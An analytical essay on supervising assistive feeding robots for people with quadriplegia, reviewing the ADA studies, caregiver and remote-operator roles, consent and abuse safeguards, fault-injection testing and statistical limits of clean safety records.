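The users resolved 47 of the 71 problems, or 66%. Researchers intervened 24 times in 298 minutes, or about once every 12 minutes. P4 resolved almost half of the 47, and full-screen pop-ups kept interrupting his use of the web page. Without his meal, users resolved 25 of 46 problems, or 54%. The paper's text appears to swap the percentages for P1 and P2. It gives 16% for P1 and 88% for P2, but by the counts in the table, P1 resolved eight of nine problems (89%) and P2 resolved two of 12 (17%).

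Interventions also became less frequent during the study, which the average of one every 12 minutes does not show. The researchers fixed faults after the first and fourth meals. They intervened 20 times in the first four meals, or once every nine and a half minutes, and four times in the last two, or once every 27 minutes. The last two meals may have gone better because of the fixes, or because both users could operate a touchscreen by hand, which let them give commands while chewing.

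Of the 24 interventions, 15 were physical, such as moving the plate or straightening the fork in the gripper. No improvement to the web page would let a paralysed user do these things, but a better plate holder or fork mount might make them unnecessary. At home, either the hardware has to prevent such problems or someone has to be near enough to fix them.

After the meal, four of the five participants, and the researcher, agreed they had felt confident they would stay safe. The users generally rated the robot at least as good as a caregiver at letting them choose the next bite and giving them a sense of independence. Five of the six reported a mental workload below the average for such surveys. The exception was P3, who also gave the system its only F. He can already feed himself with a custom tool, so he had less to gain from the robot.

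These ratings are good evidence that users felt in control but weaker evidence of safety, since people may reasonably feel safe with three researchers in the room, one of whom can shut down the robot.

### Ten meals at home

In the second study, the researcher with the C2 injury used ADA at home for five days and fed himself two meals a day. He ate in his wheelchair on three days and in bed on two. This time he could steer the arm and change its saved positions, including the one where it waits before approaching his mouth. He began every meal by checking these positions and adjusted them until the arm kept well clear of his laptop.

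When the lighting made face detection unreliable, he steered the arm to his mouth himself, but this took many small movements of the arm and its joints. He then found a waiting position from which turning only the arm's first joint would bring the fork to his mouth, so the approach took one button press.

He had done the difficult part of the correction in advance, when he had plenty of time and the fork was away from his face, so he needed only a simple command during the bite. Other users with little movement could benefit from the same approach. However, someone who bypasses face detection has to judge where the fork should stop, and a user whose head moves unpredictably would need the robot to track their head some other way.

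He also combined steering with automatic movement when picking up food. Damage to the camera mount in transit had left the camera slightly misaligned. An error of 0.05 radians (just under three degrees) moves the fork 5 mm off target for every 10 cm between camera and plate, enough to make some food roll away. When the robot missed, he sometimes let it move the fork above the food, paused it and steered the rest of the way. He said repeated automatic failures would have frustrated him, but with these options "it is within my control".

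ADA picked up at least 80% of bites automatically in five of the ten meals, and brought at least 80% to his mouth automatically in six. He made up for many of the failures by steering the robot, and he fed himself at all ten meals. An occupational therapist judged that the robot raised his independence at meals from "dependent" to "supervision", which means he still needed a caregiver nearby to help occasionally.

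Supervising the robot also took attention. He managed to eat while watching television, while his caregiver ate with him and while a caregiver did the laundry, but he could not eat and work at the same time because he had to watch the robot and could not dictate with food in his mouth. A designer who makes the user the supervisor should count this effort as a drawback, even if the user is good at supervising.

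The home study shows what a skilled user can do with variable autonomy, but its main text doesn't report how many times researchers intervened, so the number can't be compared with that for the campus meals. The study also involved a man who had helped develop the robot and already understood how it worked. Nanavati and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias and the influence of their own presence, and they plan home trials with other users.

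### Feedback that can train the policy

Most of these corrections helped with one bite or changed one setting. To avoid repeating a mistake, the robot has to learn from it. ADA can learn which of seven skewering motions suits each kind of food, but the researchers switched this off during the campus study to make the robot more reliable. With learning off, P3's robot picked up a strawberry in only four of 17 attempts, and he had to ask the researchers to change the motion.

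A takeover gives the learner a lot of information. At 20 commands a second, a ten-second correction contains 200 examples of what to do, each with a value for every direction of movement. The alternatives provide far less, so the designer has to choose questions whose answers are worth the user's effort. As a rough measure, choosing among n equally likely answers provides log₂(n) bits of information.

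| Feedback | What it tells the learner | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing one of three options | 1.6 bits, plus approval of all the detail in that option | A few clicks while the arm waits |
| Rating a movement good or bad | 1 bit | One click or word |
| Choosing the better of two movements | 1 bit | Watching both, then one click |
| Saying which of six directions would be better | 2.6 bits | A few words, with an empty mouth |
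| Marking the bad moment in a 200-step recording | 7.6 bits, plus any explanation | A few minutes after the meal |

*Choosing among options* works well because the robot supplies the detail. When an ADA user points at a piece of food, the software draws three possible outlines around it, and the user picks one or points again. An outline covers many pixels, so one choice gives the learner a complete example of where the food is. In the 2025 campus study, selecting a bite took a median of about 6 seconds or less by touch or stylus, 10 seconds with the mouth joystick and 22 seconds by voice. The voice user spent much of the extra time pointing, which suggests offering large, numbered options instead.

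A designer could do the same with movements by using the screen to show three possible paths to the mouth while the arm waits at a distance. The list should always include "none of these". Otherwise, a user shown three bad paths has to choose the least bad, and the robot will learn to treat that path as good.

*Ratings* can require no extra work from the user if the robot uses decisions the user already makes. After each pickup, an ADA user either continues to the mouth or sends the fork back to the plate, which usually shows whether the pickup worked. ADA's learning method estimates how likely each motion is to succeed with a given food and gives extra weight to motions it has little data on. With 17 attempts at a strawberry, it could have tried each of the seven motions twice and still had three attempts left for the best one. The study did not test whether this would have helped P3.

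A single rating gives less information about a long movement than about a short one. If the user marks a ten-second approach as bad, the rating does not show which of the 200 commands caused the problem, so ratings are best for short steps with a clear result. They also omit anything the user cannot feel.

*Comparisons* help when there is no clear success or failure. The user watches two approaches in recordings or a simulation and chooses the better one. The learner gives each approach a score, a and b, and assumes that the user will prefer the first with probability

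1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If the scores are 2 and 1, the predicted chance that the user chooses the higher-scored option is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until they predict the user's choices as well as possible, and the formula allows for occasional inconsistent answers. If the scores depend on features such as speed, height and angle, the learner can also use a few comparisons to estimate scores for approaches that the user has not seen.

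Choosing between two ten-second clips takes perhaps 25 seconds, so 20 comparisons take about eight minutes. The home studies described here did not train a policy from such comparisons. A video also cannot show how a fork feels in the mouth, and a preference helps only if the robot can produce the preferred movement. ADA's home user wanted the fork to come from below his eye line, but no combination of settings achieved this.

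With *short spoken corrections*, the user can tell the robot what was wrong, not just that something was. "Lower" rules out five of six directions, and its timing shows which part of the movement to change. The robot should listen for corrections between bites, when the user's mouth is empty.

Recent robots use speech mostly to identify objects. In the 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, one attempt took 1.25 minutes longer than steering by hand, partly because the robot mistook a two-coloured cup for its lid. The user learned to say "cup with lid" instead of "cup" and "energy drink" instead of "can", which improved the automatic alignment without retraining the robot. However, the user had to learn how the robot interprets words. A learning system could store each failed phrase with the one that worked and use the pair as a training example.

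Corrections to movements or settings need an extra check because the robot may apply them too widely, as FEAST did with one user's request for a drinking button. The robot should state the change it is about to make, show the result on the screen and try it away from the user's face. ADA already lets users test a new arm position immediately, and the person who used it at home did this to choose positions that suited his room.

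*Review after the event* is the closest substitute for a takeover because it removes the time pressure. After the meal, the user watches a recording, marks where the approach began to go wrong and says what the robot should have done. An engineer or a planning program can turn this feedback into the movement labels that DAgger needs. Grice and Kemp used a similar review in 2016, though not for training. Two researchers and Evans went through the record of his week and agreed on what he had been doing at each point.

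That robot saved a camera image only every four seconds. A fork moving at 10 cm/s travels 40 cm in that time, so the images could miss the whole approach to the mouth. A recording for review needs many images a second, along with the forces on the fork and the user's signals. To keep the review short, the robot could show only the moments around pauses, retries and unusual forces. The six campus meals averaged about 12 off-nominal events each, so watching a 20-second clip of each event would take about four minutes per meal.

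Before the retrained policy feeds the user, an engineer should run it on a dummy and check it against recordings of earlier meals that went well. Feedback about one food or approach can change how the policy behaves with other foods or approaches, and the user may discover this only when the fork is near their face. The robot should also keep the previous version and let the user return to it with a simple command.

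## Using caregivers and remote operators as supervisors

Even with a good interface, a user with quadriplegia cannot pull a slipped plate back into reach or clear their own blocked airway. The robot then needs a *substitute supervisor*, a caregiver or remote operator who supervises in the user's place. These supervisors differ in what they can see, how fast they can act and what they can do with their hands. The times in this table are rough estimates, and an assessor should replace them with measurements from the user's home.

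| | Caregiver beside the user | Caregiver elsewhere in the home | Remote operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees | The whole scene, including breathing, skin colour and the user's legs | Nothing until someone or something calls | Only what the cameras show |
| Time to stop the arm | About 1 second if watching, several if not | 10 to 30 seconds on foot | 2 to 3 seconds if connected and watching, minutes if busy |
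| Can do by hand | Push the arm away, refit the fork, help with choking | The same, after arriving | Only what the robot's own arm can do |
| Feels | Whatever they touch | Whatever they touch, after arriving | Usually nothing |

None of these people can reliably stop a fork that goes wrong 5 cm from the mouth at 10 cm/s, because it arrives in half a second. A caregiver feeding someone by hand does better because they can feel the user's head move through the spoon, but when watching a robot they have to rely on sight. The slow approach and low force limits are therefore still necessary, and the substitute supervisor is mainly useful after the arm has stopped.

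### The caregiver in the room

In the study by Nanavati and colleagues, an occupational therapist rated ADA's home user at "supervision", the fourth of six levels of independence on a scale from Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. The fifth level, for people who need help only before and after an activity, is the first at which the caregiver could leave during the meal.

Standing by took little effort. One caregiver checked whether the robot had dropped anything, handed the user a napkin, refilled his plate and otherwise watched the film with him. But it took time, since most of the campus meals lasted more than 50 minutes. If a caregiver has to stay for the whole meal, the robot may save them effort but not time. Another of his caregivers said that when the user was in a rush, they had no time to set up the robot and had to feed him themselves. The user said this would be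 reasonable if the setup took too long.

A supervisor's presence can also reduce the independence the robot was meant to provide. The home user said that without the researchers there, he would have taken a bite, worked for half an hour and then taken another, "guilt-free" because nobody would have been waiting for him. Tyler Schrenk, who also had quadriplegia and helped design ADA, had for a long time let only his mother feed him. He was so uncomfortable being fed by anyone else that he would sometimes rather not eat.

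A caregiver in the next room is a reasonable compromise for users like these, but the robot has to keep the user safe until the caregiver arrives, whatever goes wrong. Choking is the hardest case, because the robot cannot treat it and the user may be unable to call for help.

### Attention after months without trouble

People tend to pay less attention to a machine that rarely fails, which researchers call *automation complacency*. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian while the safety driver was looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board criticised the company for doing too little to counter complacency. That driver's only job was to watch for danger, whereas a caregiver supervising a robot at dinner is also eating, talking or doing the laundry.

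In the earlier example, one bite in 1,000 was dangerous, or about one every 11 days at three 30-bite meals a day. Suppose the caregiver at first watches half of the approaches to the mouth and catches any problem they see. They miss five of the ten dangerous bites in every 10,000. Engineers then make the robot ten times more reliable, and the caregiver relaxes and watches only one approach in 20. Now one bite in 10,000 is dangerous, and the caregiver misses an average of 0.95 dangerous bites per 10,000. The user is much safer, but almost entirely because of the robot. An assessor who still assumed that the caregiver caught half would estimate 0.5 missed bites per 10,000 and understate the risk by nearly half.

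Caregivers are unlikely to sustain closer attention for months, so it is more practical to ask for it only when it matters. A quiet tone could sound before each final approach. If the approach takes five seconds, the caregiver would need to watch for only two and a half minutes of a 50-minute, 30-bite meal. The robot could also make occasional practice calls with its arm parked and record how long the caregiver takes to come. If the safety plan assumes 20 seconds and the caregiver regularly takes two minutes, the plan has to change.

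### What an untrained supervisor does well

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) studied how experience affects the decision to step in. Twenty-seven people watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels. Eleven were novices, 11 had some knowledge of robotics, and five were experienced. The robot's run was a recording, so everyone saw the same events, including a planned failure. Participants could step in once per tunnel by placing a *waypoint*, a spot on the map for the robot to drive to. A simulation then showed how much of the tunnel the robot would have explored with that waypoint.

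Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the others, while experienced operators gave the robot more time to recover by itself. The robot explored more with help from experienced or intermediate operators than it did alone. With help from novices, it did not do significantly better than alone, partly because they often sent it in a poor direction. In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help.

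Novices rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experienced group (6.8) and well above the intermediate group (4.2), but only 19 of the 27 people answered that question. The analysis also appears to treat each person's four tunnels as independent results, which makes the differences between groups look more certain than they are.

Exploring a tunnel is very different from feeding someone, but the study suggests which controls an untrained caregiver should have. Stepping in early wasted exploration time in the tunnel. During a meal, an unnecessary stop usually causes a delay of a few seconds, so a new caregiver's caution does little harm. Choosing where the robot should go next is harder, and the novices did it badly without realising. An untrained caregiver should therefore be able to stop the arm and send it back along its safe path, but should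 not steer it near the user's face until they have practised.

Most participants, especially novices, preferred the robot to ask for help. This suits a caregiver who cannot watch all the time, but it depends on a monitor that reliably alerts them when the robot needs help.

Training also has to be repeated when caregivers change. ADA's home user had three. One of them noticed that the robot could pick up her carrots but not her courgettes, which were too soft or too small, and thought she would prepare food better after a few more meals with the robot. Each new caregiver would have to learn this, along with how to refit the fork and free the user from a stopped arm. Caregivers should practise freeing the user with the power off before they need to do it.

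### Operators in another building

A remote operator can be trained properly and can help many users, but sees the user only through cameras and controls the robot only over a network. *From Canada to Japan* (Capy, Kwok and colleagues, 2025) tested remote operation over about 10,000 km. Twenty-four people in Canada, mostly students, used handheld virtual-reality controllers to move a bottle 40 cm with a robot arm, once with a robot in the same room and once with a robot in Japan. Both times they watched the robot on a monitor that showed a front and a side view, and they had about three minutes for each attempt.

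With the robot in the room, 96% of participants completed the task, compared with 75% with the robot in Japan. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distance, because the two robots were also different models and gripped different bottles in different ways. The delay to Japan averaged about one second but was sometimes longer. Two participants said they had trouble judging depth on the screen.

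Capy and colleagues conclude that remote control may be a viable alternative to local control because they found no significant differences between the two conditions. However, participants rated the remote robot as significantly less competent. The study mostly measured how people felt about the robots, and failing to find a difference among 24 people does not show that none exists. A researcher stood beside each robot with an emergency button, so the trial did not test whether a remote operator could keep people safe.

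For a feeding robot, the delay is a serious problem even if the operator has a clearer picture. With the reaction times from the earlier stopping example, a one-second delay means the arm starts to brake only after 2.3 s, when a fork moving at 10 cm/s has travelled 23 cm.

Cameras can also lose sight of the user at an important moment. *Humanoid Robot RHP Friends* (Benallegue, Lorthioir and colleagues, 2024) describes a humanoid robot that moves patients by pushing a lifting device made for human caregivers. When a patient is on the device, their body blocks most of the robot's camera view, so the robot finds its way by tracking the bed. A remote operator using the same cameras would see little of the floor ahead or the patient's feet.

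Engineers can send forces back to the operator's hand, but a one-second delay can then make the robot swing back and forth, because the operator reacts to a push that is already over. Showing the force as a number or colour on the screen is safer, although it covers only the places where the robot has sensors.

Capy and colleagues used a hold-to-run trigger, which the operator must keep pressed for the robot to move. This suits remote control as long as the robot treats missing messages as a released trigger and can still back away from the user's face without the operator if the connection fails.

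### Scheduled experts and remote advice

Companies already sell remote help with home robots. 1X's *NEO* page offers a humanoid that does household chores by itself, and owners can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide it through chores it does not know. OODA Loop's *1x neo household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* gives a price of at least $20,000 and notes that 1X had not specified which tasks the robot would do without help.

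*Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, describes the expert as a 1X employee in the United States who wears a virtual-reality headset and sees through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head. The owner must approve the expert's access by voice or phone, and lights on the robot's ears change colour while a person is in control. Owners can also use a headset to steer the robot themselves from anywhere. In an early test for journalists, with a person controlling every movement, the robot took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher.

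NEO is built for chores, not personal care. According to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, it cannot pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things. The owner books NEO's remote expert in advance, which works well for laundry. The service could not supervise a feeding robot as it stands, because nobody can predict when the user will cough and need help.

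RHP Friends comes closer to help on demand. It does routine transfers by itself, and a remote operator takes over for unusual jobs, such as resetting a circuit breaker. For now, a person monitoring the facility has to request the switch, or the patient can, for example by voice. Benallegue and colleagues propose a pool of operators shared between hospitals and care homes, which would be especially useful late at night when few caregivers are on duty. Operators could have different skills, and people whose physical limitations keep them out of traditional care work could do the job from home. This staffing model remains a proposal. The team demonstrated the robot at a trade fair in 2023, three times a day for three days.

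Robotaxi companies have had to make a similar choice. SAE International, an engineering standards body, distinguishes *remote assistance*, in which a person gives a driverless car information or advice while the car's software steers and brakes, from *remote driving*, in which the person steers and brakes in real time. Waymo describes its remote staff as assistants. When a car needs help with a blocked lane, it sends them a question, and they answer or suggest a route that the car can reject. Vay, a German company, uses remote driving to bring empty rental cars to customers, who then drive themselves.

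Remote assistance suits a feeding robot much better than remote driving does. The operator could choose between "withdraw", "try the pickup again" and "wait for the caregiver", and the robot would carry out the choice within its own force and speed limits. A one-second delay would then lengthen the meal by a second instead of making the fork overshoot. The arm should move away from the face before it waits for the operator, as a robotaxi pulls over before it waits for advice.

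### How many robots one operator can serve

In the campus study, ADA's users needed a researcher about 4.8 times an hour. Suppose each call takes an operator two minutes on average, and one operator serves five robots in use at the same time. The operator receives 24 calls an hour and spends 48 minutes of each hour on them, which is a load of 80%. If calls arrive at random and their lengths vary widely, the standard formula for a simple queue gives

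mean wait = call length × load / (1 − load) = 2 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 8 minutes

Callers therefore wait an average of eight minutes for an operator who is free for 12 minutes of every hour, because calls often arrive while another is in progress. The formula assumes that new calls arrive at the same rate however many robots are already waiting. With only five robots, this overestimates the wait, since a robot that has stopped to wait usually makes no further calls. The last column of the table allows for this.

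| Robots per operator | Load in the simple queue | Mean wait, simple queue | Mean wait if waiting robots make no new calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 0.9 min | 0.3 min |
| 3 | 48% | 1.8 min | 0.6 min |
| 4 | 64% | 3.6 min | 1.0 min |
| 5 | 80% | 8.0 min | 1.6 min |
| 6 | 96% | 48 min | 2.2 min |

Even on the more favourable assumption, the operator would be busy for about half of the calls from five robots. In the simple queue, about one caller in nine would wait more than 20 minutes. A safety plan should be based on these long waits rather than the average wait.

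If ten operators share one queue for 50 robots, the load is still 80%, but the mean wait in the same kind of queue falls from eight minutes to about 25 seconds, because all ten are rarely busy for long. But the operator who answers may never have met the user and may not know, for example, that they cough after every drink.

Both calculations assume that calls are unrelated, but they won't be if a network fault or a bad software update affects every robot at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars sent confirmation requests at dark traffic lights at about the same time, and the backlog left some of them waiting in the road. Feeding robots would also be busiest at mealtimes, so a provider needs to plan for the number of robots in use at dinner rather than the daily average.

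Most of ADA's 4.8 calls an hour needed physical help, so they would not have suited a remote operator. If remote operators took only the software calls (nine of the 24), five robots would create a load of 30%, and the mean wait in the simple queue would be under a minute. But each user would still need someone in the room about once every 20 minutes. Until the hardware improves, remote operators can reduce the work of a caregiver in the home but cannot replace the caregiver.

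Whether a wait of eight minutes is acceptable depends on what has gone wrong and where the arm has stopped:

| Failure | Can it wait eight minutes? | Who can deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| Fork about to hit the face | No, there is less than a second | The robot itself |
| User choking | No, lack of oxygen can damage the brain within minutes | Someone in the home |
| Arm pressing on a numb leg, headache or flushing | No | Someone in the home; a remote operator may be able to back the arm away |
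| Arm blocking the user's screen or joystick | Only if the user is comfortable and can still call for help | Either |
| Software crash with the arm away from the face | Yes | Remote operator |
| Repeated failure to pick up a piece of food | Yes | User or remote operator |
| Plate out of reach or fork loose, arm away from the face | Yes | Someone in the home |

A remote operator who learns that a user is choking can still call an ambulance and alert a neighbour. The operator should have the user's address and the phone number of someone with a key before the first meal.

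### Whose command wins

When two or three people can command the robot, they will sometimes disagree. Only one person should control it at a time, and the user's screen should show who that is. The software should not blend their commands, because if the user steers left around a cup and an operator steers right, the average path goes straight into the cup. But the robot should obey a stop command no matter who sends it.

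It is harder to say whether a caregiver may overrule a user who is capable of making the decision. For example, a user with a weak cough may want to keep eating steak when the caregiver thinks it is too dangerous.

Disability-rights advocates have a strong argument for leaving control with the user. In the independent living movement, independence means controlling one's own life, including the help one receives, rather than doing everything unaided. Able-bodied diners can eat steak too fast and talk while chewing, and nobody else can press a button to stop them. Advocates speak of the "dignity of risk" because when other people remove every risk from someone's life, they also remove many of that person's choices. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises disabled people's equal legal capacity and their right to live independently. In England and Wales, the Mental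 Capacity Act states that an unwise decision does not by itself show that someone lacks capacity. A robot that lets caregivers overrule the user at will would leave the user with less control than the law gives them.

The duty-of-care argument is also serious. A paid caregiver may have to answer to an employer, a regulator or a court if the user is hurt. They may see danger the user cannot feel, such as the robot's elbow against a thigh. A user who is choking cannot explain what they want, and the caregiver has to attempt the rescue. It seems unreasonable to make a caregiver load a fork with food they believe may kill the user.

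These arguments conflict less if the robot handles immediate danger differently from a continuing disagreement. A caregiver should be able to stop the arm and move it away from the body at any time, because there may be no time to discuss it. Once the arm is clear and the user can communicate, the caregiver should explain why, and the user should decide whether to continue. The exception, as with any restart, is a stop caused by pressure that the user cannot feel, which someone else should check first. The caregiver may still refuse to cut up the steak, but should not be able to lock the user out of the robot over a disagreement.

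This arrangement assumes that the user can understand the risk and decide. A caregiver's disagreement is not evidence that the user can't. If illness or medication sometimes affects the user's judgement, the user can set out while well who should make which decisions at those times. A remote operator knows less about the user than a caregiver does and should have less authority. The operator could stop or withdraw the arm, but should need the user's confirmation before moving it towards the user's body.

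### Consent and privacy during intimate care

NEO's privacy settings are designed for housework and can fail someone who needs personal care. The company promises to blur people in the video, and owners can put rooms such as the bathroom off limits. But as SMARTmania points out, the robot does not enter a forbidden room, so it cannot clean there. A user who needs help with washing would have to choose between privacy and care. Blurring has a similar problem, because an operator supervising feeding has to see the user's mouth, and one supervising washing may have to see the user's skin.

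A designer can reduce what the operator sees. For many calls, force readings and an outline of the body would be enough to decide whether to back the arm away. If the operator needs a picture, the robot could send a still image of one area after the user agrees. The camera should be connected only during the call. Users should also be able to choose who may see them undressed, as they can with caregivers who come to the house.

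Consent has to come from the person on camera, but NEO's controls belong to the owner, who might be a relative or a care agency. Someone who cannot speak or hold a phone needs to be able to use their own switch or eye tracker to refuse a connection. They also need to know when someone is watching. A person lying on their side in bed may not see coloured lights on a robot's ears, so the robot should also announce the operator aloud.

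Agreeing to be helped is also different from agreeing to be recorded for training. 1X wants data from customers' homes to improve its robot. Ynetnews' *NEO* reports that first buyers must agree to let employees control the robot and see into their homes through its cameras, but TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes a company FAQ that lets owners opt out of helping to improve the robot. A customer who buys a robot to fold laundry can cancel the order if they dislike the terms, but a user who depends on a robot to eat has much less freedom to refuse. The provider should therefore offer that user the same service whether or not they agree to be recorded for training.

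### Preventing abuse of control

Disabled people are at higher risk of abuse, and the abuser is often someone they depend on. A robot that can feed a person when no caregiver is present may reduce that dependence, but it can also give an abuser new ways to harm them. A relative could watch through the cameras from another city, change the settings to make meals unpleasant, or stop the robot as a punishment. Someone who broke into the account could move the robot's arm next to the user's face.

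The rule that anyone may stop the robot makes some of this easier, so it needs safeguards. After a caregiver's stop, control should return to the user once the arm is clear and any necessary check is complete, unless the caregiver stops the robot again. The robot should record who stopped it, who connected and who changed a setting. The user should be able to read this record, and the people it describes should not be able to erase it. If stops become frequent, the robot could offer to send the record to an advocate or friend the user has chosen in advance.

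No remote command, whoever sends it, should be able to raise the robot's maximum force or speed, disable the user's stop button or switch off the announcement that an operator has connected. The user also needs a way to call for outside help that does not go through the robot or the caregiver's phone, and a way to remove someone's access without asking that person to do it.

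## Testing whether the robot can be left alone with the user

Before a caregiver leaves the user alone with the robot, someone has to find out how much of the robot's good performance depended on the people nearby. Published trials seldom show this.

### How a trial hides its supervisors

*Balancing Efficiency and Comfort in Robot-Assisted Bite Transfer* (Belkhale, Gordon and colleagues, 2021) compared four ways for a robot to bring a carrot to someone's mouth. Six non-disabled people aged 19 to 55 took part. The researchers did not recruit people with motor impairments, citing COVID-19 and safety concerns. Each participant received 32 deliveries, which took 9 to 17 seconds each.

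Participants chose whether to hold the stop button or keep it on a side table next to them, and a researcher sat at the table. When the force on the fork went above about 0.25 N, the robot stopped following its path and gave way. The fork would also break away from the gripper under too much force, though this never happened. Participants gave the robot an average safety rating of 4 out of 5.

The participants also had some protection that the researchers did not design. They were told to sit still but tended to move back instinctively when the fork came from above, close to the face. A user with a high spinal injury and a headrest could not do this. An assessor should log each backward movement as an intervention, because it may have prevented a contact that the intended user would have felt. Belkhale and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to people with limited upper-body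 movement.

Testing a robot with its intended users doesn't show that it can be left alone with them if researchers keep helping, as they did about once every 12 minutes in ADA's campus study. The University of Washington's news article about ADA reports that users successfully fed themselves in both studies and mentions their "kill button", but it leaves out the researchers' interventions, which a family would need to know about when deciding whether to go out during dinner.

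The tests in *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* also moved on to disabled participants, but kept an experimenter at the stop button. Yang and colleagues add that much of the research on sharing control with a robot takes place where failures have minor consequences, and that few robot arms have been used repeatedly in homes.

*A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)* (2026) describes a home pilot of a robot that guides people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. The researchers examined whether participants could use the robot with minimal help, and whether the team could monitor and update it remotely. This robot is much safer to leave alone with someone than one that feeds them, but a feeding trial could measure the same things.

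### Removing the supervisors on paper

The first step is to list every failure and name who should catch it. Nanavati and colleagues compiled such a list with Tyler Schrenk. It has 15 entries, five each for the user, the robot and the surroundings, from a partly eaten bite to a failed network. The list is a good starting point, but it omits spasms, silent choking and an arm pressing on a numb leg, which an assessor should add.

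The second step is to cross out each supervisor in turn and see what protection remains:

| Failure | Who catches it in a trial | What remains when the user is alone |
|---|---|---|
| Plate slides out of reach | Researcher moves it back | Nothing, but the user only loses the rest of the meal |
| Fork twists in the gripper | Researcher straightens it, perhaps unasked | A camera check before the approach, if the robot has one |
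| Robot misjudges where the mouth is | User or researcher presses stop | User's stop, slow approach, force limit |
| Stop switch slips out of reach | Researcher notices and refits it | Slow approach, force limit |
| Arm presses on a numb thigh | Researcher sees it | Nothing, unless the arm can sense contact along its length |
| User chokes silently | Anyone at the table | Nothing |

"Nothing" is an acceptable answer for the plate but not for the thigh. Someone has to stay within reach of any user at serious risk of choking, as they would at a meal without a robot.

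The assessor should also cross out pieces of equipment, since several protections may depend on the same one. ADA's laptop runs the robot's software and reads the stop button through an audio socket. If the laptop freezes, the user may lose both, so the assessor needs to find out what the arm's own controller does when commands stop arriving.

### Logging every intervention

During the trial, somebody should record each intervention, noting the time, who acted, what they did, whether the user had asked for it, and a judgement of what would have happened without it. ADA's published log separates physical help from software help for each meal, which is more than most trials report.

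Help the user didn't ask for is easy to miss. A researcher who sees a crooked fork may straighten it without thinking, and the log then records a successful bite. Staff should wait until the user asks, unless someone could get hurt. Waiting also shows whether the user notices the problem.

The log should start before the first bite. At the home of ADA's user, one researcher set up the robot and had it pick up test bites before each meal, while another cut the food. They then placed the stop button near him. If a caregiver skips the test bites, no one will notice that the camera is misaligned until the user is trying to eat.

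### Testing the stop and causing faults on purpose

The user should test their stop signal in the conditions that make it hardest to give. One safe way is to park the arm in front of the user's face, cut its power, and connect the stop switch to a timer. A buzzer then sounds at unpredictable moments while the user chews, and they have to signal. About half of these tests should come at the end of a meal or late in the day, and some should be in bed if the user eats there.

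If all 60 tests succeed, the assessor can be 95% confident that the user misses fewer than 5% of signals under those conditions. At three tests per meal, this takes 20 meals, or about a week. The approach speed should be based on the slowest responses, since a speed based on the average would leave the user unprotected about half the time. A buzzer is easier to notice than a fork that is slightly too high, so the assessor should add time for noticing the problem.

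The next step is to inject faults, which means causing them deliberately to see how the robot responds. Any fault that could lead to contact belongs on a dummy:

| Fault | How to cause it | The robot passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Force sensor goes silent | Unplug it at each stage of a bite, with a dummy | The arm stops within the planned distance |
| Mouth detected 2 cm too high | Shift the position in software, with a dummy | The peak force stays below the limit for that part of the face |
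| Camera picture freezes | Replay the last image, with a dummy | The arm stops approaching |
| Head jerks forward | Move the dummy's head with a motor | The utensil gives way |
| User's tablet disconnects | Switch off its wireless connection, with the arm out of reach | The arm pauses and the stop button still works |
| Stop switch comes unplugged | Unplug it before and during a movement, with the arm out of reach | The arm refuses to start, or stops |

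The staff on duty should not know which fault is coming or when, because if they knew, they would watch more closely than a caregiver does on an ordinary evening. They should also wait a fixed time before helping, so that the robot has to deal with the fault by itself.

### Withdrawing supervision in stages

Once the robot has passed these tests, the supervisor can move away gradually. The meal counts below are suggestions, since no study cited here has tested such a schedule.

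| Stage | Supervisor | Move on after | Go back a stage if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beside the user, holding a stop button | 20 meals in which only the user had to stop the arm | The robot fails a repeated fault test (stop using it until someone has fixed the fault) |
| 2 | Beside the user, helping only on request or to prevent injury | 20 meals without help to prevent injury | The supervisor has to prevent an injury |
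| 3 | In the next room, with an alarm | 40 meals, with every practice call answered in time | A call fails or help comes too late |
| 4 | On call, while the user is alone for agreed periods | Regular reviews | The stop fails, the arm touches the user unexpectedly, or the user's health changes |

When the robot gets a new policy, the user should go back to stage 2, whatever stage they had reached. Some users will never reach stage 4 for eating because they might choke, but they may reach it for having the robot hold a towel or hairbrush.

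The 80 meals before stage 4 would take about 67 hours at 50 minutes each. This is enough time to find out whether the robot suits this user, their chair and their caregivers, but far too little to detect a rare failure, so the assessor needs data from many users for that.

### How little a clean record proves

Suppose serious events occur at an average rate of r per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−rn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

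r = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, with n as the number of patients (above 30). *Detecting a single event* (Bland, 2013) uses a stricter version that allows a probability of 2.5%, which gives about 3.7/n.

For a user who spends two and a half hours a day eating with the robot, the rule gives:

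| Hours without a serious event | Highest rate still plausible | For this user |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | One in 5 hours | Every two days |
| 100 | One in 33 hours | Every two weeks |
| 1,000 | One in 333 hours | Every four months |
| 30,000 | One in 10,000 hours | Every 11 years |

Nanavati and colleagues report more than 15 hours of feeding across their two studies. Even if no serious event had occurred in 15 hours, the studies would have ruled out only rates above one every five hours. In the carrot study, the fork never broke away in 192 deliveries, but the true rate could still be as high as one in 64. At that rate, a user who takes 90 bites a day would expect it to happen more than once a day.

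Collecting 30,000 hours would take one user 33 years, or 33 users one year. The robot's true event rate also has to be well below the target for it to have a good chance of passing. If the rate is one in 10,000 hours, the robot has a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 hours without an event. At one in 100,000 hours, the chance is 74%. After one serious event, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the trial would need about 47,000 hours in total to support the same claim.

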